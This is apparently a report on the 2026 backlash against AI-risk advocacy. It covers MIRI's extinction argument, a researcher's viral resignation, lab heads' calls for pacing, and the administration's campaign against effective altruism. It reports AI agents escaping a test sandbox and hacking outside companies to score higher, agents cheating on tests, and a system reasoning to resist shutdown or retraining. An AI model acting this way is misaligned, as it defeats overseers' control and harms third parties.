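# Public and political backlash against AI risk and superintelligence advocacy

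## Who warns about superintelligence, and what counts as a backlash?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Several leading AI companies have set out to build it. For more than twenty years, a small group of researchers and campaigners has warned that such a system could escape human control and end human life. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. AI risk advocates are the people and organisations that publicly give this warning and call for any kind of action on it. Critics often call them "doomers", but many people given that label prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

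In 2026, warnings about superintelligence reached a mass audience. Some people turned against AI, others turned against the advocates, and many agreed with the advocates.

### The core warning

The argument has three steps, and a critic can reject any one of them without rejecting the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was among the first groups to work on the problem. MIRI's *The Problem* presents the most uncompromising version of the argument.

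The first step in the argument is that AI progress has no reason to stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game, studied no human games, and played better than any human within three days. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering. Computer hardware switches far faster than neurons fire, and AI systems can help build better AI systems, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks this loop has started. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it had become better at building its successors.

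The next problem is that engineers train a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, describes two ways this goes wrong. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators but no better at getting the answer right. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

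The last step of the argument is that a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would not be as easy to fix as a misplaced coin. Shutting it down or retraining it would stop it from reaching its goal, so a capable system would have reason to prevent both, even without a fear of death or any other feeling. MIRI compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which works around whatever its opponent puts in the way. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, so the system would also compete with people for resources. On this account, extinction requires no malice, and MIRI likens humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a building site.

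Advocates differ widely on how likely this is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has suggested 10% within twenty years, and at another time more than 50%. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go very badly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. These estimates are not fully comparable, because MIRI's assumes no strong policy response and Amodei's is not limited to extinction, and nobody has a tested method for producing them.

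Bengio and colleagues were more reserved. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the evidence was not enough to tell whether the behaviour seen so far would develop into one. More evidence came on 21 July, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies in order to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents pursued an aim their makers had not intended and got past a barrier built to hold them, which is roughly what the second and third steps predict. The incident is weaker evidence on whether people could still correct a far more capable system. Amodei conceded that it hurt nobody and did little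 economic damage, but argued that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

### Who the advocates are and what they want

Independent researchers have held the hardest positions. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could stop the work if they chose. Others ask for less. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published proposals for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as a government influencing when systems above a set capability level get built in its territory. The group gave existential risk as its reason, as MIRI does.

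Campaign groups seek large numbers of signatures for such positions. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* has since gathered 71,390 signatures. The prohibition would leave most AI alone, and the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* praises AI tools that help people flourish. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until federal rules exist.

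Employees of the main AI companies asked for something milder in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help develop the technical and political means of slowing down in case the need arose, but did not demand a slowdown. OpenAI's response, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

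The heads of AI laboratories also warn about the technology they sell. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also accepted outside evaluators. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, preferred that rival companies review one another's models before release, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had his own plan for an industry standards body. None of them offered to stop, and in November Amodei called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quoted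 that passage alongside several advocates who thought his plan too weak. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project feared that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval.

Much of this disagreement is about how far extra time would reduce the risk. Amodei believes that another year or two spent studying today's models could reduce it greatly, because those models are now capable enough for researchers to learn something from them. MIRI thinks the same technical problem could easily take several generations of researchers to solve. People who accept MIRI's estimate will think Amodei's programme only slightly delays disaster, while those who accept Amodei's will think a worldwide ban gives up cures and economic growth for little gain in safety, and perhaps helps authoritarian states that ignore it. The advocates have never shared one programme, so a law that satisfies some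 of them can dismay the rest.

### Effective altruism

Many advocates have some connection with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of it as both a research field and a social movement. It grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and its early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that AI became another cause because some members, known as longtermists, give great weight to people not yet born, who would never live if a catastrophe wiped out humanity. Groups linked to the movement have for years funded AI safety work, including people who want companies building advanced AI restrained,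 but one of these groups, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also reportedly gave $30 million to one such company, OpenAI, in 2017. Anthropic's early staff and funders also had close ties to effective altruism, though neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. The movement's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was convicted of fraud. In September 2026, the Trump administration made the movement a target.

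### Two backlashes, and a third response

Backlash against the technology is hostility to AI itself. People express it by demanding bans or moratoria, stigmatising AI, or obstructing it locally. On 14 July 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, ordered a one-year halt to the construction of data centres, where companies train and run AI systems. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* reported that AI lobbyists feared other states would copy the order.

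Most opposition to data centers has little to do with extinction. Grist's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* counted more than 800 groups in 49 states. They complain about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks, and they distrust technology companies. In the first three months of 2026, at least 75 projects, together worth roughly $130 billion, stalled or did not go ahead.

Advocates of a worldwide halt can welcome these fights over data centres. MIRI wants tight control over the hardware that advanced AI needs, and each blocked data centre makes that hardware a little harder to use. The fights also bring in voters whom arguments about misaligned goals would not have reached. But a moratorium is bad news for an advocate who runs a laboratory. Amodei's plan depends on companies in democracies continuing to build, staying ahead of authoritarian rivals and delivering the medical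 benefits he hopes for, and a construction ban does nothing to establish whether a given model is safe. Even advocates of a halt have reason to be cautious about their new allies, because a company that paid for its own power and kept its cooling fans quiet might satisfy many of the neighbours while still working towards superintelligence.

Backlash against the advocates is hostility toward the people who give the warnings, in the form of ridicule, accusations of bad faith or official attacks. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said, in remarks that Scribner reported. Trump does not oppose AI, and his administration wants American companies to develop it faster.

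Hostility to AI and attacks on AI risk advocates can occur in the same episode. Humans First, an activist group fronted by conservatives, planned protests against data centres across the United States for 18 July 2026. The investor Marc Andreessen, a major Trump donor, then helped to spread a claim that the group was really socialist. The thread he amplified pointed to an article that called the group a product of effective altruism. The accusers were attacking the advocates supposedly behind the protests.

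Researchers in the field often labelled "AI ethics" tend to think that people overstate the speed of AI progress, and that talk of human-level machines distracts from harms AI already does. They also favour regulation. Such arguments are disagreement rather than backlash unless they attack the advocates' honesty or motives, as some critics do.

Other people accepted the warnings. On 3 September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws responded to reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. They wrote in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that these events should serve as "a warning shot". The statement supports the warnings, so it is not backlash, even though it is bad news for AI companies. Some cases are both support and backlash. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would ban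 a kind of AI for the same reasons the advocates give.

### From specialist forums to mass attention

Before 2014, it was mostly specialists who discussed the risks of superintelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In 2012, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk. Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and remarked that some circles still ignored the issue or regarded it as science fiction.

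Prominent people joined the warnings about superintelligence in 2014. In April, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a widely noticed article, which *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists among several events of the period. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) recounts the milder view of Bill Gates, who expected the worry to become serious only some decades after machines had begun to take over jobs. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined thirty years of the *New York Times* and found that discussion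 of AI had grown sharply since 2009 and remained more hopeful than fearful, even as worry about losing control of AI increased.

Two open letters followed in 2023. The Future of Life Institute published one asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments, an idea that Amodei still thinks made little sense at the time. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the other, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed the statement. That November, governments held their first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The attention did not last, and by late 2025 the advocates were on the defensive, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users and investors began to talk of an AI bubble.

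This reversed in the summer of 2026. In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape in July, and a week later the laboratory staff published their statement. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, Amodei published his essay, and The Business Times wrote that anxiety about severe AI risks had "begun to enter the mainstream".

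## How did the warnings reach a mass audience in September 2026?

The warnings reached most of their audience within a week. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, a little-known researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all backed a call for slower AI development. None of the ideas was new, as people at the same companies had been writing milder versions all summer for far fewer readers.

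### The July letter

In June, Anthropic appealed only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, Scientific American reported. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. Anthropic disclosed breakouts of its own that summer. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* puts that disclosure and OpenAI's announcement about a week apart.

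thezvi reproduced the employees' letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier". Its argument is short. AI companies are close to automating AI research, so the abilities of AI systems may soon grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together, which is why the signers turned to the US government.

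akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Amodei also signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers disagreed among themselves. That may be why they asked for a way to slow AI development without asking anyone to slow down. The state lawmakers who wrote to the laboratories in early September were blunter. They wrote, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website, that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

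### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on his departure just before 8 p.m. Eastern time on 8 September, and he posted seven messages on X within twenty minutes, according to The Daily Wire.

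Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. He thought many at OpenAI carried on because they had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories but less so about a global race, and thought that preventing one might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In the last post, he urged other researchers to speak up.

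Coxon did not report any misconduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* relays his statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that the pressure to win would eventually force companies to cut corners. He also gave up equity by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

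Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied within minutes. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, and Pachocki wrote that "extreme caution" was needed.

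By Wednesday the first post had over 115 million views. It had 142 million after roughly a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and 169 million by Sunday morning. Coxon appeared on Fox News and CNN. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risk "scary as hell". The Daily Wire cites a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who responded to the post by calling for regulation, three of them Republicans. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

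### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026, though press accounts disagree about the day. The essay is dated only "September 2026". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* gives the date of his call as Sunday 13 September, but *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) quoted the essay, along with replies from Altman and Musk, at 3:46 p.m. on Saturday.

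Amodei said he changed his mind because of the speed of recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not list Coxon's resignation as a reason. It may have affected the timing, but the plan to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic was probably more than four days old. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which also suggests that the laboratories were moving before Coxon posted.

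The other laboratory heads agreed on the direction but little else. Musk replied only "Dario is right", and later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

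On Sunday Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) replied that the two men agreed only on the diagnosis. Coxon thought a private company should not be starting the "endgame" and suggested a possible temporary ban. Amodei's pacing excludes any halt to training, and Anthropic would keep building. By Monday President Trump had rejected the whole idea.

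In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults completed on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll gives a better idea of the audience than X's view counts, which record each time a post appears on a screen and so can count one person many times. Some respondents will have exaggerated, but the story had clearly reached many people beyond X.

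### Why did earlier warnings stay small?

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon reached more than a hundred times as many in less time. Neither seniority nor novelty explains the gap. Geoffrey Hinton is far better known than Coxon and had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger. A 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers had already found a median estimate of a 5–10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

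Lichtenberg mainly suggests that Coxon reached a public already angry about data centres. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not yet a political issue. Polling by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup shows opinion shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon posted, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity rates. Gallup and Economist/YouGov each found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their own area, more than oppose a nuclear plant. An Associated Press poll found that about 60% supported limits on new data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or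 restrict construction.

This explanation fits Hinton, Leike and Sharma, who all spoke before or during the turn. It fits the July letter less well. The letter set off no comparable reaction, although majority opposition was months old by then and Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, had two weeks earlier described the push for a moratorium on data centres as "going mainstream" among Democrats. American electricity bills also do not explain the British reaction. The anger may explain the politicians' response better than the readers', since a senator who called for restraint on AI companies in September was joining an existing majority.

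The incidents with AI agents have a similar weakness as an explanation. They gave the public a real case of AI disobeying its makers, and Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack in his thread. But the letter appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when the story was fresher than it was in September. The incidents do help explain the laboratory heads' positions, since Amodei named the attack as a reason and Altman was talking about pacing by the end of July. Noahpinion mentions another recent shock, that AI solved a mathematical problem that had stood for almost a century, but admits not knowing why Coxon's post in particular took off.

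According to paddo, the warnings reached a mass audience because of how Coxon's colleagues replied. Colleagues who stayed had met earlier resignations with silence, but Coxon's confirmed his account, and one of them gave a number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a view to themselves voice it once they see others doing so. This explanation is complicated by the fact that more than a thousand insiders had already spoken up in July.

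But in July they endorsed a cautious request for tools, whereas in September they endorsed the claim that their own work might kill everyone.

The message had also changed. Leike's best-known line is a complaint about company culture and Sharma's names no culprit, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Coxon said who might die, by when and at whose hands, and he gave up his shares to say it. The clearest difference between July and September is that someone with something to lose made a blunt claim and current employees immediately confirmed it. On present evidence, this looks like the best explanation for why the warnings reached a mass audience, but it rests on comparing a few cases that differ in many ways.

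Luck could still explain much of the audience's size. A handful of posts reach enormous audiences while similar ones get little attention, and early sharing can make the difference. The Daily Wire notes that staff of three advocacy groups reposted Coxon within 15 minutes, and treats this and the newspaper exclusive as signs of a coordinated operation. paddo sees an ordinary press embargo instead. Either way, advocates had promoted earlier warnings too. Yudkowsky had spent years trying to publicise the danger "with little luck", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

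### How a cascade works

In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people repeat it more, whether or not it is true. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the idea in a 1999 law review article. It starts from people's habit of judging how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example.

Someone voices a fear, and a vivid case makes it easy to remember. Listeners who know little about the subject take the speaker's alarm as evidence and pass it on. Others join in or keep quiet about their doubts, because dissent would make them look callous or foolish. Journalists and politicians respond to the growing concern, which spreads the fear to more people, and the process repeats. Campaigners who understand this process can try to start it deliberately.

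One part of this process, an information cascade, depends on inference alone. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hint about it that is right two times in three. The first two people follow their hints and both endorse the claim. A third person whose own hint points the other way now has two hints in favour and one against, so endorsing is the better bet. Everyone afterwards is in the same position and endorses the claim whatever their own hint, so even millions of later endorsements add no evidence to the first two. The first two people will both endorse the claim four times in nine if it is true, and one time in nine if it is false.

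Lichtenberg stresses that Kuran and Sunstein's account does not require the original claim to be false. Once a cascade is under way, it spreads a true warning as easily as a mistaken one, so neither Coxon's 169 million views nor calling the episode a cascade is evidence about whether he is right. Hubinger's reply is different because he was drawing on his own work. It is good evidence of what a senior safety researcher believes, but weaker evidence of what superintelligence would do.

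### What would separate the explanations?

Hour-by-hour view counts would help most in explaining why the post spread. If views rose sharply only after Hubinger and the others replied, their support probably drove the increase. If views were already rising sharply, Hubinger and the others may have replied because the post was spreading. The published totals start at 115 million views, by which point every proposed cause could have had an effect. X's records of what its software recommended, and to whom, could show how much the early reposts mattered.

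If the data-centre explanation is right, interest in Coxon should have been greatest where residents were already fighting a construction project, after controlling for education and party. Interviews could also show whether people who shared the post had previously complained about data centres or had become interested in AI through news of the Hugging Face attack.

Researchers can test the effect of repetition directly. They could show one group Coxon's argument once, a second group the same argument many times from different accounts, and a third group the argument with Hubinger's endorsement. Higher estimates in the second group would suggest an effect of availability, and higher estimates in the third would suggest an effect of trust in insiders. The role of luck is the hardest to measure because the events of September happened only once. Further resignations would provide some evidence.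 If equally blunt posts that colleagues support just as promptly reach only a few million people, much of Coxon's audience was probably due to luck.

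## How did the Trump administration and its allies turn on the advocates?

Investors and AI companies had been organising against AI risk advocates for about three years before President Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026. They had already developed most of the accusations he used, and one of the investors, David Sacks, had run AI policy from the White House. Trump turned a dispute within the technology industry into a matter of party loyalty, though some Republicans did not treat it as one. Within weeks, his own officials were studying the risks he had dismissed.

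### Opposition before September 2026

Effective accelerationism, whose name parodies effective altruism, spread through Silicon Valley in 2023. According to Mother Jones, its followers believe that faster technological progress, including faster AI, will help humanity survive and spread consciousness across the galaxy. Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known statement of similar views, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, that October. He listed existential risk among the ideas he was fighting, and argued that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. The manifesto gave people with money in AI a moral reason to oppose restraint, in addition to their financial one.

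The first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced in February 2024 with the backing of the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test them for catastrophic harms and keep the ability to shut them down. Andreessen's firm, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, and critics argued that it would drive research out of the state and discourage companies from releasing models openly. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. At that stage the dispute did not follow party lines. Newsom and Nancy Pelosi, one of the bill's most prominent opponents, were both Democrats, like Wiener.

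In 2025 the opposition gained a place in the federal government when Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's AI and crypto "czar". In July he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, whose launch Fortune (2025) called a "victory lap" for the accelerationists. The plan warned that state laws could "smother" American innovation, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of the administration. Sacks wanted preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. Only weeks before the plan's release, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration published a framework for a national law. By October 2026 Congress had still passed no broad law on AI, as WKNO's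 *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) noted, while California and other states had laws of their own.

By November 2025, Sacks was also calling the advocates a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported that month that he claimed Open Philanthropy had funded a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap cannot show what effect the funding had.

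The industry had meanwhile set up Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who was running for Congress and had written a state AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field, and Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* judged that the attack helped his campaign.

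A marketing agency working for Build American AI, the sister organisation of the super PAC Leading the Future, offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. One of Build American AI's contractors ran a site on which AI-generated "journalists" smeared the industry's critics. Leading the Future said it had not known about the site and had dropped the vendor.

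Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* also linked Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after the organisation filed its founding papers, and started posting about AI when the organisation began to campaign in October 2025. "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly a man who had quit his job to warn the world, started posting about AI the same day. He once answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. Two weeks later someone attacked Sam Altman's property, and people associated with the super PAC blamed inflammatory language from AI's critics. If the accounts were linked to Build American AI, some of that language came from the industry's side.

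### The campaign of September 2026

Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* responded to Coxon's resignation by suggesting that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation. They linked it to the coming elections and to the big laboratories' competition from open-source AI, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). Trump adopted a version of this story on Monday 14 September.

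In a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social, Trump described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, accused Democrats of stoking the panic and called himself "the Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad things, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. That day he also called Jensen Huang during a live interview at the podcast's conference in Los Angeles, and repeated the word "hoax" on the call. Huang put him on speakerphone in front of thousands of investors and executives. Trump told them that data centres were "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", but acknowledged that "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

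Vice President JD Vance rejected the call for rules the same day, for a different reason. He told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared the request to "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic took him to mean that large firms wanted rules that would favour them over their competitors, a form of regulatory capture.

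Trump also found the executives' request odd, but only because he assumed that rules might cripple their companies. By his account, regulation would hurt American laboratories and help China, while by Vance's it would help the largest American laboratories and hurt smaller ones. Vance's objection leaves open whether superintelligence is dangerous. Someone who shares it could still favour strict rules that restrict the biggest firms most, whereas someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to want any rules.

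The Defense Department attacked effective altruism by name. The X account of its research and engineering office, which Emil Michael heads, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in the same week. Another post read "No dooming". Michael told Fox News that effective altruists were spending heavily in Washington as part of a "coordinated campaign to scare people", and that the resulting decisions would "benefit some of these incumbents". His argument combined Trump's claim of a conspiracy with Vance's suspicion of large companies. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was treating such posts as an organised effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

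Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him alongside Michael. His complaint fits the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic much better than it fits anything Coxon or MIRI had said about extinction.

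Sympathetic newspapers and commentators made the attack more personal. The *New York Post* described effective altruists as "woke elitists" and globalists who believed in open borders. It then ran a story about the love life of Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, that barely discussed his work. The activist Chris Rufo joked that no committee with a "they/them" on it would ever make a good decision about AI.

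In the week of 21 September, a memo against effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and described it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare. It named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the movement's network and noted that Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. It also brought up abortion and veganism, without connecting either to Dario Amodei. AFP later called the document a White House memo in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026), but Curi and Caputo report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the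 White House.

The campaign against Amodei was partly about slowing AI and partly about Anthropic, which the administration already disliked. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his call, but Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration that year, and people around Trump thought the company had too many Biden-era liberals on its staff. Months before the campaign, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

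### How the dispute fitted an old pattern

A partisan cue is a signal from party leaders about which side of an issue their supporters should take. It works best when the new issue resembles an old one, because people can reuse a judgement they have already made. Trump grouped warnings about AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes. Supporters who accept that grouping can dismiss the warnings without considering whether engineers can control a superintelligent system.

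He drew the fullest comparison with climate change, writing that the people who said AI would destroy the world and data centres were bad for a neighbourhood were the same people who had once said climate change would end the world. He called them revolutionaries for "a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that the public would soon learn who these people were really working for.

The administration and its allies argued that the United States was winning an AI race with China, so anyone who wanted to slow down was helping China, whatever their intentions. They also cast effective altruists as a familiar target, an educated elite that tells ordinary people what is good for them. The movement's membership made this easy. In a 2024 survey of members that Forlini cites, 70% leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also criticized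 the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

Basu thinks Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement, and the calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. A simpler motive, fear for the stock market, may have mattered as much. Shares in AI companies had been holding the market up, and Forlini reports that the administration worried about what a slowdown would do to it.

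The claim of a conspiracy fitted the facts badly. The best-known warnings came from the heads of companies that Trump was promoting, so he had to explain why the industry would conspire against itself. He also treated opponents of data centres as part of the plot, including many conservatives who objected to their electricity bills.

### Republicans who did not follow

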